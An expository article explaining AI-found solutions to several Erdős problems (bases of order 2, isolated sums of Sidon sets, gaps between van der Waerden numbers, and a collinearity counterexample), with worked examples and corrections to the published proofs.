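A split can keep both lower densities positive and still leave long gaps in the sumsets. To answer 741(ii), we need a basis with a few indispensable members, so that whichever part lacks one of them misses a long run of sums.

Tsoukalas and colleagues start with all natural numbers. For each positive integer k, they set P = 100^k and remove the numbers from 5.5P to 11P + k, except for 10P, which they call an "oasis".

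| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 10,000 |
| Zone | 550 to 1,101 | 55,000 to 110,002 |
| Surviving element | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Members after the zone | 1,102 to 54,999 | 110,003 to 5,499,999 |
| Run of sums that need the surviving element | 1,100 and 1,101 | 110,000 to 110,002 |

The set therefore consists of the numbers from 0 to 549, then 1,000, then the numbers from 1,102 to 54,999, then 100,000, and so on.

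To show that this is a basis of order 2, we only have to check the missing numbers inside the zones, since any member n is n + 0. We can write each missing number in one of two ways:

| Numbers | Method | First sum | Last sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 to 1,098 | Halve | 275 + 275 | 549 + 549 |
| 1,099 to 1,101 | Use 1,000 | 1,000 + 99 | 1,000 + 101 |
| 55,000 to 109,998 | Halve | 27,500 + 27,500 | 54,999 + 54,999 |
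| 109,999 to 110,002 | Use 100,000 | 100,000 + 9,999 | 100,000 + 10,002 |

For an odd number, the two halves differ by 1, as in 551 = 275 + 276. In every zone, the halves lie between 2.75P and 5.5P, and the numbers we add to 10P lie between P − 1 and P + k. The previous zone ends at about 0.11P and the current one begins at 5.5P, so all of these numbers are members.

The written proof is less precise about where to change methods. It halves the numbers in the "lower half" of a zone and uses the surviving element for the "upper half". Taken literally, this fails for 900, which is in the upper half of the first zone but smaller than 1,000. Changing at 10P also fails, because 100,600 − 100,000 = 600 is in the first zone. We have to keep halving until just below 11P. Like the gap in the proof for Problem 26, this error affects only the written proof.

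However the set is split, one part does not contain 1,000. If that part had members u and v with sum 1,100, and v were at least as large as u, then v would be between 550 and 1,100. The only member of the set in that range is 1,000, so 1,100 is not a sum of two members of that part. The same reasoning excludes 1,101. In general, if a sum lies between 11P and 11P + k, its larger term lies between 5.5P and 11P + k and must be 10P. The part without 10P therefore misses all k + 1 numbers from 11P to 11P + k.

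The part that lacks the surviving element can change with k. For example, A₁ might contain 1,000 while A₂ contains 100,000. But there are infinitely many surviving elements and only two parts, so at least one part lacks infinitely many of them. Its sumset misses longer and longer runs, so it cannot have bounded gaps.

Splitting this basis into its even and odd members shows how both answers can hold for the same set. All the surviving elements are even. The sums of two even members are all the even numbers, so they have density 1/2 and no gap longer than 2. The sums of two odd members include every positive even number except for a few just above each 11P, such as 1,100 and 1,102, or 110,000 and 110,002. These omissions are rare enough that the sums still have density 1/2, so the split meets the standard of 741(i), but it fails that of 741(ii) because the gaps grow without limit.

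### OpenAI's construction

*Short proofs in combinatorics and number theory* (Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues, 2026) gave a different answer to 741(ii) in March 2026, two months before the AlphaProof Nexus preprint. An internal OpenAI model found the proof, and the human authors edited it for clarity. It is unclear from these dates which system found its proof first, because the AlphaProof Nexus preprint came after the announcements on Bloom's site.

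The OpenAI basis starts with 2 and 3. For each Q = 1, 5, 25, 125 and so on, it then adds the single number 4Q, the numbers from 5Q to 6Q − 1, and the numbers from 10Q − 1 to 15Q:

2, 3, 4, 5, 9–15, 20, 25–29, 49–75, 100, 125–149, 249–375, ...

The indispensable member is 4Q, without which no two members add up to any number from 9Q to 10Q − 1. For Q = 5, these are the numbers from 45 to 49, which are 20 + 25, 20 + 26 and so on up to 20 + 29. No other pair works:

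- Two members up to 15 add up to at most 30.
- A member up to 15 plus a member from 20 to 29 gives at most 44.
- 20 + 20 is only 40.
- Two members from 25 to 29 give at least 50.
- Any sum with a member from 49 upwards is at least 51.

The other sums fit together without gaps. For Q = 5, the earlier members from 10 to 15 give the sums from 20 to 30 among themselves. Adding 20 to them gives 30 to 35, and adding 25–29 gives 35 to 44. After the critical stretch from 45 to 49, sums of two members from 25–29 cover 50 to 58. Sums that use the block 49–75 then extend the range to 150. Each further stage multiplies these ranges by about 5, so every number from 4 onwards is a sum. Adding 0 and 1 to the set covers the first four numbers and changes only the last number in each critical stretch.

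Alexeev and colleagues also state explicitly, as the final step, that one part contains infinitely many of the numbers 4Q, so the other part's sumset has arbitrarily long gaps. Tsoukalas and colleagues find a gap in one part for each k but do not explain why the same part has infinitely many of these gaps.

The runs of missing sums are much longer in the OpenAI construction. They make up a tenth of the numbers below 10Q, whereas the AlphaProof Nexus basis guarantees a run of only 11 numbers near 1.1 × 10²¹. This difference comes from a cautious choice of zone, not from the method. If each zone ended at 15P instead of 11P + k, the differences n − 10P would still be at most 5P, so every number would remain a sum of two members. The sums from the part without 10P would then miss every number from 11P to 15P, more than a quarter of the numbers up to 15P.

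Erdős may have been close to such a construction himself. Alexeev and colleagues note that theirs strongly resembles one that he and Melvyn Nathanson published in 1975, nearly two decades before the question appeared in print. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro made fewer than ten attempts at 741(ii) without solving it, although it reproduced the upper bound in the paper's first result and all of the third result.

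## How many isolated sums must a Sidon set have? (Problem 152)

Problem 152 asks whether large Sidon sets, whose sums of two members are all different, must have many isolated sums, with no other sum directly next to them. For example, the Sidon set {1, 2, 5, 11} has ten sums, which form six runs of consecutive integers:

2, 3, 4 | 6, 7 | 10 | 12, 13 | 16 | 22

The sums 10, 16 and 22 are isolated. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer is yes. According to the theorem, a Sidon set with n members has at least

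(n² − 100n − 16)/16

isolated sums. For large n, this is about an eighth of all the sums.

### What mathematicians knew about the runs

In *On sum sets of Sidon sets. I* (1994), Erdős, Sárközy and Sós proved that the sums of a Sidon set with n members form at least cn² runs, for some fixed c > 0. They ended the paper with a list of open problems, including whether the number of runs of length one must tend to infinity as n grows.

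O'Bryant (2004), in *A Complete Annotated Bibliography of Work Related to Sidon Sequences*, remarked that a more careful proof gives at least (n² − n − 1)/4 runs. A Sidon set with n members has n(n + 1)/2 sums, so the average run length is at most about 2. The bound does not guarantee even one isolated sum, because it allows every run to have length two.

Some runs can be much longer. The same three mathematicians showed in *On sum sets of Sidon sets. II* (1995) that, for Sidon sets of numbers up to N, the longest possible run has length between a constant multiple of N^(1/3) and a constant multiple of √N.

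In December 2025, Bloom's catalogue still listed the question as open, with a note that there might even be a constant multiple of n² isolated sums. It recorded no Lean version then, so volunteers seem to have added the statement only shortly before the system's run in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 152*, the documentation for the Lean file, now lists the original question and the stronger n² version as separate theorems, both proved by the company's agent.

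The formula above implies both, but it gives no information about small sets. At n = 100 its value is −1, and it first becomes positive at n = 101.

| Members | Sums | Isolated sums guaranteed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5,151 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 20,100 | 1,249 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 56,249 | 11.2% |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 6,187,499 | 12.4% |

### From sums to differences

The proof compares the set of sums, S, with the set of differences, D. In a Sidon set, no two ordered pairs of distinct members have the same difference, because a − c = d − b would give a + b = c + d. D therefore has n(n − 1) nonzero members plus 0, for a total of n² − n + 1, about twice as many as S.

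The Sidon set {1, 4, 10, 12} shows how neighbouring sums are related to neighbouring differences. Its only neighbouring sums are 13 = 1 + 12 and 14 = 4 + 10. We can rearrange these four numbers to get neighbouring differences:

- 12 − 10 = 2 and 4 − 1 = 3
- 12 − 4 = 8 and 10 − 1 = 9

Reversing the subtractions gives −3 and −2, and −9 and −8. So one pair of neighbouring sums corresponds to four pairs of neighbouring differences, and D contains no other neighbouring pairs.

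The same relation holds approximately for every Sidon set and every distance k. Let Nₖ(X) be the number of pairs in a set X that are exactly k apart. We count the ordered quadruples (a, b, c, d) of members with

a + b + k = c + d.

A pair of sums at distance k gives four quadruples, since we can swap a with b and c with d, unless one of the sums is a double such as 5 + 5, where swapping changes nothing. There are n doubles, and each belongs to at most two pairs at distance k, so at least Nₖ(S) − 2n pairs give four quadruples.

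The equation also says that the differences a − c and d − b are k apart. A nonzero difference determines the two members it comes from, so two nonzero differences at distance k correspond to exactly one quadruple. The difference 0 is an exception because it arises in n ways, but the pairs that include it account for at most 2n quadruples. Together, these counts give

4Nₖ(S) ≤ Nₖ(D) + 10n.

In the other direction, every pair of differences at distance k gives at least one quadruple, and every pair of sums gives at most four. Therefore

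Nₖ(D) ≤ 4Nₖ(S).

The written proof by Tsoukalas and colleagues omits this second inequality, which it needs for k = 2. Together, the two inequalities show that Nₖ(D) and 4Nₖ(S) differ by at most 10n, which is negligible compared with n² when n is large.

### Why every run cannot have length two

Counting neighbouring pairs is not enough to settle the question. D has about n² members and therefore at most about n² neighbouring pairs, so S has at most about n²/4 such pairs. Since S has about n²/2 members, it has at least about n²/4 runs, which is O'Bryant's bound up to a small error.

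Suppose every run in S has length two. Then S has about n²/4 neighbouring pairs, so D has about n² neighbouring pairs, nearly as many as it has members. This is possible only if almost all of D consists of long runs. But long runs also contain nearly as many pairs at distance 2, and at distance 3, as they have members. D would therefore have about n² pairs at each of the distances 1, 2 and 3, and S would have about n²/4 at each.

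Runs of length two cannot satisfy this. If every run in S has length two, a pair at distance 2 occurs only where a single missing integer separates two runs, as 8 separates 6, 7 from 9, 10. Each such gap gives one pair at distance 2 (7 and 9) and two at distance 3 (6 and 9, 7 and 10). S would therefore have at least twice as many pairs at distance 3 as at distance 2, but the comparison with D requires about equal numbers.

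The actual proof also handles mixtures of isolated sums, runs of length two and longer runs. It uses three facts about pairs that hold for any finite set of integers.

### Three facts about pairs

Let X be a finite set of integers. Let I be the number of isolated members and V the number of interior members, meaning those with both neighbours in X. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the numbers of pairs in X at distances 1, 2 and 3.

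**Fact 1:** 2N₁ = |X| + V − I, where |X| is the number of members.

To see this, count the neighbours of every member. The total is 2N₁, because each neighbouring pair contributes two. Interior members have two neighbours, isolated members have none, and all others have one, so the total is also |X| + V − I. For the sums of {1, 2, 5, 11}, |X| = 10, N₁ = 4, V = 1 and I = 3, and 8 = 10 + 1 − 3.

**Fact 2:** 4N₁ + N₃ ≤ 3|X| + 2N₂.

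Tsoukalas and colleagues prove this by looking at four consecutive integers at a time. Let w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃ be 1 for those that belong to X and 0 for the others. Then

w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₀w₂ + w₁w₃ ≥ w₀w₁ + 2w₁w₂ + w₂w₃ + w₀w₃.

There are only 16 patterns to check, and the inequality holds for all of them. Here are five:

| Pattern | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 5 | 5 |
| 0110 | 2 | 2 |
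| 1001 | 1 | 1 |
| 1101 | 3 | 2 |
| 1010 | 3 | 0 |

We now add these inequalities over all positions of the four integers. On the left, every member of X counts three times and every pair at distance 2 counts twice. On the right, every neighbouring pair counts four times and every pair at distance 3 counts once. This gives Fact 2.

There is also a way to prove it without checking patterns. The square (w₀ − w₁ + w₂ − w₃)² is never negative. If we expand it, add up all positions and divide by 2, we get

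3N₁ + N₃ ≤ 2|X| + 2N₂.

Fact 2 follows by adding N₁ ≤ |X|, which holds because each member has at most one neighbour directly above it.

**Fact 3:** 2N₂ ≤ N₃ + 2V + 2I.

Suppose x and x + 2 are in X. If x + 1 is also in X, it is an interior member; otherwise, we call the pair a gap. With G gaps, N₂ = V + G, so it remains to show that 2G ≤ N₃ + 2I.

Suppose X has a gap between 7 and 9. If 6 is in X, then 6 and 9 form a pair at distance 3. If 6 is not in X, then 7 is isolated. Similarly, if 10 is in X, then 7 and 10 form a pair at distance 3, and if 10 is not in X, then 9 is isolated. Each gap thus gives two items, each either a pair at distance 3 or an isolated member.

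A pair at distance 3 can come from at most one gap, because exactly one of the two integers inside it must be missing, and that integer identifies the gap. But an isolated member can come from two gaps if it lies between them. For example, the Sidon set {1, 3} has the sums 2, 4 and 6, and the isolated sum 4 is an end of both gaps. Counting isolated members twice therefore gives 2G ≤ N₃ + 2I.

In the preprint, Tsoukalas and colleagues explain this the wrong way round, saying that two gaps can share a pair at distance 3 but not an isolated sum. That would give 2G ≤ 2N₃ + I, which is false for the sums 2, 4 and 6. These have two gaps, three isolated sums and no pairs at distance 3, so the inequality would read 4 ≤ 3. The mistake is only in the explanation, because they state the correct inequality and use it in the rest of the proof. It does not affect the Lean proof.

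### Combining the facts

We start with Fact 2 for the set of differences:

4N₁(D) + N₃(D) ≤ 3|D| + 2N₂(D).

The comparison between D and S lets us replace these pairs of differences with pairs of sums. The error is at most 40n for the first term and 10n for the second, while the replacement on the right adds no error:

16N₁(S) + 4N₃(S) ≤ 3|D| + 8N₂(S) + 50n.

From here on, V and I refer to S. Four times Fact 3 gives 8N₂(S) ≤ 4N₃(S) + 8V + 8I. When we substitute this, the pairs at distance 3 cancel:

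16N₁(S) ≤ 3|D| + 8V + 8I + 50n.

By Fact 1, the left side equals 8|S| + 8V − 8I. The interior sums now cancel too, leaving only the isolated ones:

16I ≥ 8|S| − 3|D| − 50n.

Since |S| is about n²/2 and |D| is about n², the first two terms on the right come to about 4n² − 3n² = n². The number of isolated sums is therefore at least about n²/16.

The exact sizes of S and D give a slightly better result than the one in the preprint:

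I ≥ (n² − 43n − 3)/16.

This bound is positive from n = 44 instead of n = 101. Tsoukalas and colleagues allow 100n for the errors, twice what is needed, and round the sizes of both sets. Neither choice affects the leading term, n²/16, so the guaranteed share for large sets remains one eighth.

### The best possible share

It appears to be unknown whether one eighth is the best possible share. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not construct Sidon sets with few isolated sums, so they have a lower bound but no matching upper bound.

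The densest Sidon sets among the numbers up to N have about √N members and therefore about N/2 sums, as Ruzsa notes in *Sumsets of Sidon sets* (1996). According to O'Bryant, Erdős and Róbert Freud proved that the members of such a set are spread evenly over the range. So about half of the integers near N are sums, and this proportion falls steadily to 0 towards 2 and 2N.

If the sums were otherwise scattered at random, a sum near N would be isolated with probability 1/4, since each of its two neighbours would be missing with probability 1/2. Near the ends, almost every sum would be isolated. Averaged over the whole range, about 46% of the sums would be isolated, or 0.23n², which is nearly four times the proven minimum. This is a rough estimate, and a Sidon set with more structure might have far fewer isolated sums.

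### Infinite sets and the sizes of gaps

The catalogue entry mentions a similar question about infinite Sidon sets. The members of such a set up to any N form a finite Sidon set, so the theorem applies to them, but it does not show where their isolated sums lie. Any that are larger than N may no longer be isolated in the infinite set's sumset, because larger members can produce sums next to them. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the infinite set's sumset has isolated sums. Google DeepMind lists the infinite version as still to be stated in Lean.

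Problem 153, another question from the 1994 paper, is whether the average squared distance between consecutive sums must tend to infinity as a Sidon set grows. It was also open in Bloom's catalogue in December 2025. The new theorem doesn't settle it, because an isolated sum can be just 2 away from the sums on either side, so even if every sum were isolated, the average squared distance could be as small as 4.

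## Do the gaps between van der Waerden numbers grow without limit? (Problem 138, variant)

However we colour the numbers from 1 to 9 in red and blue, three equally spaced numbers will share a colour. In 1927 Bartel van der Waerden proved that for every k there is an N such that every red-blue colouring of the numbers from 1 to N contains a monochromatic k-term progression (k equally spaced numbers of one colour). The smallest such N is called the van der Waerden number W(k).

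AlphaProof Nexus proved that the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) tends to infinity, because

W(k + 1) ≥ W(k) + k.

The proof takes about ten lines and uses only elementary arithmetic.

### The known values

The colouring RRBBRRBB of the numbers from 1 to 8 contains no monochromatic three-term progression, so W(3) is at least 9. To show that W(3) is exactly 9, suppose some colouring of the numbers from 1 to 9 also avoids such progressions. We may assume 5 is red, because otherwise we could swap the colours.

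- If 4 and 6 are both blue, then 2 and 8 must be red because of the progressions 2, 4, 6 and 4, 6, 8. But then 2, 5, 8 are all red.
- If 4 is red, then 3 and 6 must be blue, so 9 must be red. This forces 1 and 7 to be blue, then 8 to be red and 2 to be blue. But then 1, 2, 3 are all blue.
- If 6 is red, the previous argument works in mirror image.

The number of cases grows very quickly with k. Apart from the trivial W(1) = 1 and W(2) = 3, mathematicians know only four exact values for two colours. *Exact Values and Bounds for Four Color Quadratic Polynomial van der Waerden* (2026) lists them as W(3) = 9, W(4) = 35, W(5) = 178 and W(6) = 1132. The value of W(6) dates from 2008, according to a text hosted by Simon Fraser University. There are 2^1132 ways to colour 1,132 numbers with two colours, a count with 341 digits, so a computer cannot check them one by one.

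### What Erdős asked

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 138*, the documentation for the Lean file, attributes four questions about the growth of W(k) to Erdős's 1980 and 1981 papers.

| Year | Does this tend to infinity? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | W(k)^(1/k) | Open |
| 1980 | W(k)/2^k | Yes, proved in August 2026 |
| 1981 | W(k + 1)/W(k) | A yes would also settle the question about W(k)^(1/k) |
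| 1981 | W(k + 1) − W(k) | Yes, proved by AlphaProof Nexus |

The main question is whether W(k)^(1/k) tends to infinity, which would mean that W(k) grows faster than every exponential function. If W(k) were exactly 2^k, for example, W(k)^(1/k) would always be 2. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

Erdős and Richard Rado showed in 1952 that W(k) grows at least exponentially. The gaps therefore cannot all stay below a fixed bound, since W(k) would then grow at most linearly. This does not settle the 1981 question, because W(k) might still rise by only 1 or 2 at infinitely many k and by much larger amounts at other k. A proof has to rule out small gaps for every large k.

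### The proof

We can colour the numbers from 1 to W(k) − 1 without a monochromatic k-term progression, by the definition of W(k). We then colour the next k numbers, one at a time, and try to avoid monochromatic progressions of k + 1 terms. If we succeed, the numbers up to W(k) + k − 1 have a colouring with no such progression, so W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k.

We colour each new number x red unless this completes a red progression of k + 1 terms, in which case we colour it blue. This rule fails only if blue would also complete such a progression. There would then be k red numbers

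x − s, x − 2s, ..., x − ks

and k blue numbers

x − t, x − 2t, ..., x − kt.

The steps s and t are both at most k − 1. The original colouring has no monochromatic k-term progression, so the red numbers must include at least one new number. The largest of them, x − s, is therefore at least W(k). Since x is at most W(k) + k − 1, s is at most k − 1. The same argument applies to t.

Going t steps back from x along the red progression leads to x − ts, which is red because t is less than k. Going s steps back along the blue progression leads to x − st, which is blue because s is less than k. These are the same number, which cannot have both colours, so at least one colour is always available.

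The last step works even if s and t equal k, so we can add one more number than Tsoukalas and colleagues do. This gives

W(k + 1) ≥ W(k) + k + 1,

which is exact for k = 1, since W(2) = 3 and W(1) = 1.

### An example with k = 3

We start from RRBBRRBB and add 9, 10 and 11 while avoiding monochromatic progressions of four terms. The rule makes all three red. For 11, for example, the three earlier terms would have to be 8, 9, 10 or 5, 7, 9 or 2, 5, 8, and each of these triples contains a blue number. The result is

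RRBBRRBBRRR.

To see why at least one colour must have been available for 11, suppose that 8, 9 and 10 were all red, ruling out red, and that 5, 7 and 9 were all blue, ruling out blue. These progressions have steps 1 and 2, so both contain 11 − 1 × 2 = 9, which would have to be both red and blue.

Under the same rule, 12, 13 and 14 become blue and 15 becomes red, but neither colour works for 16. Red would complete 1, 6, 11, 16, and blue would complete 4, 8, 12, 16. The steps are now 5 and 4, so counting back from 16, the two progressions would not meet again until 16 − 20 = −4, before either one starts. The rule therefore cannot get past 15 from this starting point, although W(4) = 35 means that a suitable colouring of 34 numbers exists.

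### How weak the bound is

| k | W(k) | W(k + 1) | Actual gap | Gap guaranteed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 35 | 26 | 3 |
| 4 | 35 | 178 | 143 | 4 |
| 5 | 178 | 1,132 | 954 | 5 |

Each actual gap in the table is between four and seven times the previous one, while the guaranteed gap grows by 1 each time. One reason for the difference is that the proof uses only colourings that begin with a longest possible colouring for k, and the longest colourings for k + 1 need not begin that way.

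Adding up the guaranteed gaps, even with the extra 1, gives only W(k) ≥ k(k + 1)/2. For k = 20 this is 210, but a 1968 construction shows that W(20) is more than 9.9 million. The theorem still settles the gap question because its bound on the gaps holds for every k and tends to infinity. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus found this proof using between a fifth and a half of the resources the simplest version needed.

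### Unequal lengths and more colours

In the comments on his site, Bloom pointed out that the argument also works if the forbidden lengths differ between the colours. Let W(k, l) be the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N contains a red progression of k terms or a blue one of l terms, as in Open Problem Garden's *van der Waerden*. Then

W(k + 1, l + 1) ≥ W(k, l) + min(k, l).

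We add min(k, l) numbers, so each step is smaller than both k and l. The meeting point x − st therefore lies within both progressions.

If k stays at 3 while l grows, the guaranteed gap stays at 3. The argument also requires both lengths to increase. If the blue length stayed at l, a blue progression of l − 1 terms could block a new number. The original colouring may already contain such progressions, with steps of any size, so we could no longer bound t.

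Bloom also asked what the argument can prove for W_r(k), the corresponding number for r colours. A direct extension gives

W_r(k + 1) ≥ W_r(k) + k + r − 1

for r ≥ 2. A new number x has no available colour only if every colour has a progression of k terms leading to x. No two of these progressions can have the same step, since they would share a number. By the argument above, no two can both have steps of at most k. At least r − 1 of the steps are therefore different numbers greater than k, so the largest is at least k + r − 1. But if we add only k + r − 1 numbers, every step is at most k + r − 2.

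Each additional colour thus raises the guaranteed gap by only 1. For three colours, the bound guarantees a gap of at least 5, and the actual gap is W₃(4) − W₃(3) = 293 − 27 = 266.

### The best known bounds on W(k)

The 1968 construction is due to Elwyn Berlekamp, who proved that W(p + 1) is greater than p × 2^p for every prime p. For p = 3, it repeats the pattern RRBRBBB three times, which colours 21 numbers without a monochromatic four-term progression. Berlekamp showed that three more numbers can be added without creating one.

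The pattern comes from a finite field, a system in which we can add and multiply strings of p zeros and ones. Every string except 00...0 is a power of a single string α. Let U be the set of strings that begin with 0. Berlekamp's colouring colours a number n red if αⁿ is in U and blue otherwise, so the pattern repeats every 2^p − 1 numbers.

If the numbers n form an arithmetic progression, the strings αⁿ form a geometric progression, in which each string is the previous one times a fixed factor. Unless this factor is 1, we can get every string by adding strings chosen from any p consecutive terms. These p strings cannot all be in U, because adding strings that begin with 0 never gives one that begins with 1. So p numbers in arithmetic progression cannot all be red. If p + 1 numbers in arithmetic progression were all blue, adding each string to the next would give p strings that begin with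 0 and form another geometric progression, which is again impossible.

The factor is 1 only if the step is a multiple of 2^p − 1. But p repetitions of the pattern are too short to contain p + 1 numbers that far apart.

The Lean file's documentation misprints Berlekamp's bound as p^(2^p). For p = 5 that would be about 2 × 10²², far above W(6) = 1132. The Lean statement has the correct formula.

For 58 years, nobody matched Berlekamp's bound for general k. The best general result was that W(k) is at least a constant multiple of 2^k, which Jakub Kozik and Dmitry Shabanov proved in 2016. Campos, Fox and Schildkraut (2026), in *A new lower bound for two-color van der Waerden numbers*, then proved that

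W(k) ≥ (1 − o(1)) × k × 2^(k−1),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as k grows. This answers Erdős's question about W(k)/2^k, since the ratio is at least about k/2. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the colouring.

The new colouring combines several of Berlekamp's. For large k, we can write k − 1 as a sum of three or four different primes, each at least roughly k/4. Each prime has its own Berlekamp pattern, and we colour a number blue if it is blue in an odd number of these patterns. The combined pattern's period is the product of the individual periods, which is just under 2^(k−1), and we can use the pattern k − 1 times in a row.

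For small k, other colourings do much better. *Polychromatic blocks and explicit lower bounds for multicolour van der Waerden numbers* (Kim, 2026) uses one based on squares modulo a prime to show that W(12) is more than 638,727, while 12 × 2^11 is 24,576.

The best general upper bound, which Timothy Gowers proved in 2001, is vastly larger:

W(k) ≤ 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^(k+9))))).

For k = 3, the innermost power is 2^12 = 4,096. The next is 2^4096, which has 1,234 digits, and three more exponentiations follow. The true value of W(3) is 9. Ronald Graham offered $1,000 for a proof that W(k) is always less than 2^(k²).

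The main question now has an answer for three or more colours. Fox and Hunter (2026) proved in *Three-color van der Waerden numbers grow super-exponentially* that W₃(k) is greater than 2^(k × log\* k / 4) for all sufficiently large k. Here log\* k is the number of times we must take the logarithm, starting from k, to reach 1 or less. Since log\* k tends to infinity, W₃(k) eventually outgrows every exponential function. But log\* k grows extremely slowly. If k has a million digits, log\* k is only 4, and the bound is just 2^k.

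Erdős guessed that two colours behave the same way, but thought a proof would be very difficult. Other mathematicians conjectured that, with r colours, the k-th root of the van der Waerden number tends to r. Fox and Hunter's theorem refutes that conjecture for three or more colours. For two colours, the known bounds are consistent with W(k)^(1/k) tending either to 2 or to infinity.

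## Must a point set with few collinear triples split into finitely many sets with none? (Problem 846)

Points in the plane are in general position if no three of them lie on one line. In Problem 846, A is an infinite set of points, and for some fixed ε > 0, any n points of A include at least εn in general position. The question is whether A must be a union of finitely many sets in general position.

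AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer is no. In its counterexample, any n points include at least n/2 with no three on a line, but the whole set cannot be split into finitely many subsets with no three on a line. The points correspond to the edges of an infinite graph, and three points lie on a line exactly when their edges form a triangle.

### The question from 1992

Erdős published the question in a 1992 paper on his favourite problems in combinatorics. According to Lesniak Foster's review in *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös*, the paper is organised like one of Erdős's talks. It reports progress on five earlier problems, then presents nineteen problems, some old and some new. *Problem #846*, Open-access mathematical research insights' January 2026 copy of Bloom's catalogue entry, credits the question to Erdős, Jaroslav Nešetřil and Vojtěch Rödl.

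The converse is easy. If A is a union of five sets in general position, then at least a fifth of any n points of A belong to the same set, so ε = 1/5 works. The problem is whether every set that satisfies the condition is a finite union of sets in general position.

Many sets fail the condition. A 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 points, but a subset in general position contains at most two from each column, so it has at most 200 points. For larger grids, this share tends to 0. A set can fail even if no line contains four of its points. The copy of Problem 589 from Open-access mathematical research insights cites a 2018 result by Balogh and Solymosi that some such sets of n points have at most about n^(5/6) points in general position.

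For finite sets, the condition gives a splitting. If ε = 1/2, we can split any million points of A into at most 20 sets in general position. Each step removes a set in general position that contains at least half of the remaining points, so none are left after 20 steps. But a billion points may take 30 steps, and an infinite set has finite subsets of every size. The problem is whether one fixed number of sets is always enough.

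Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 846*, the documentation for the Lean file, calls sets in general position "non-trilinear" but otherwise follows the catalogue's wording closely. The question does not use the word "density", which caused the ambiguity in Problems 125 and 741(i).

### Turning edges into points

A graph consists of vertices and of edges that join pairs of them. In a complete graph, every two vertices have an edge between them. The construction starts with an infinite complete graph whose vertices are numbers and sends the edge {x, y} to the point

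(x + y, x² + xy + y²).

For the vertices 1, 2 and 4, the three edges give these points:

| Edge | x + y | x² + xy + y² |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 | 7 |
| {1, 4} | 5 | 21 |
| {2, 4} | 6 | 28 |

The slope from (3, 7) to (5, 21) is 14/2 = 7, and the slope from (5, 21) to (6, 28) is 7/1 = 7, so all three points lie on one line.

The same happens for any three vertices a, b and c. The slope between the points for {a, b} and {b, c} is

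(c² + bc − a² − ab)/(c − a) = (c − a)(a + b + c)/(c − a) = a + b + c.

This formula treats the three vertices alike, so the other two pairs of points have the same slope. The full equation of the line is

Y = (a + b + c)X − (ab + bc + ca),

which is Y = 7X − 14 in the example.

We can also see this without algebra by placing each vertex x at the point (x, x², x³) in space. Between the vertices x and y, for each unit of change in the first coordinate, the second changes by (y² − x²)/(y − x) = x + y and the third by x² + xy + y². The point for an edge therefore gives the edge's direction. The three edges of a triangle lie in a plane, and the directions within a plane correspond to the points of a line, so the triangle's three points lie on one line. Five suitable vertices give the Desargues configuration, which has ten points on ten lines, with three points on each line.

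### Why no other three points lie on a line

If the vertices are 1, 2, 3 and so on, three points can be collinear even when their edges do not form a triangle. For example, the edges {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} each have endpoints that sum to 7, so their points (7, 43), (7, 39) and (7, 37) lie on a vertical line.

AlphaProof Nexus prevented such accidents by using the numbers 100^(4^n) as vertices. The first three are 10⁸, 10³² and 10¹²⁸, and each is the fourth power of the one before. Different edges have different sums because each vertex is more than twice as large as any earlier one.

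Take three different edges, let z be the largest vertex among them, and let w be the number just before z in the sequence, so that z = w⁴. There are three cases.

- **All three edges contain z.** Call them {z, p}, {z, q} and {z, r}. The slope from the first point to the second is z + p + q, and the slope from the first to the third is z + p + r. These differ because q and r differ, so the points are not on a line.
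- **Exactly two edges contain z.** Call them {z, p} and {z, q}, and let {u, v} be the remaining edge. By the equation above, its point lies on the line through the other two only if

  z(u + v − p − q) + (p + q)(u + v) − pq = u² + uv + v².

If {u, v} is the edge {p, q}, the edges form a triangle and the equation holds. Otherwise u + v and p + q are different whole numbers, so the term with z has absolute value at least w⁴. The other terms total at most 4w², too little to cancel it.
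- **Only one edge contains z.** The points of the other two edges have second coordinates of at most 3w² and first coordinates that differ by at least 1, so the line through them has a slope of absolute value at most 3w². But the slope from either of these points to the point of the edge with z is more than z − 1, which is far steeper.

Tsoukalas and colleagues distinguish the same three cases but use a determinant that is 0 exactly when three points lie on a line. Its largest term is too big for the other terms to cancel. The vertices grow much faster than necessary, since the slope argument works whenever each vertex is a whole number greater than four times the square of the previous one, as in 1, 10, 1,000, 10,000,000.

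### Half of the points are always in general position

Any n points of A correspond to n edges of the graph. If some n/2 of these edges contain no triangle, their points are in general position.

To find them, we assign each vertex to one of two groups by tossing a coin. Each edge joins the two groups with probability 1/2, so on average n/2 of the edges do, and some division must have at least that many. The edges between its two groups form a bipartite graph, meaning that no edge joins two vertices in the same group. A bipartite graph contains no triangle, because two of any three vertices belong to the same group.

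So A satisfies the condition with ε = 1/2. No larger ε works for this set, because Willem Mantel proved in 1907 that a triangle-free graph with m vertices has at most m²/4 edges. For 1,000 vertices that is 250,000 of the 499,500 possible edges, or 50.05%, and the share approaches 50% as the number of vertices grows.

### Ramsey's theorem

Suppose A were a union of r sets in general position. We could then colour each edge by the set that contains its point, using one colour per set. A monochromatic triangle would give three points of the same set on one line, which is impossible. But by Ramsey's theorem (1930), every r-colouring of the edges of a large enough complete graph contains a monochromatic triangle.

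Six vertices are enough for two colours. Any vertex has five edges, so at least three of them have the same colour, say red. Consider the vertices at the other ends of three such edges. If a red edge joins any two of them, it completes a red triangle. If not, the three edges between them form a blue triangle.

With three colours, 17 vertices are enough. Any vertex has 16 edges, so at least six have the same colour, say green. If a green edge joins two of the six vertices at the other ends, it completes a green triangle. Otherwise, the edges among the six use only the other two colours, which is the previous case. The same step works for any number of colours.

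| Sets in the union | Vertices that are enough for a contradiction | Points that these vertices give |
|---|---|---|
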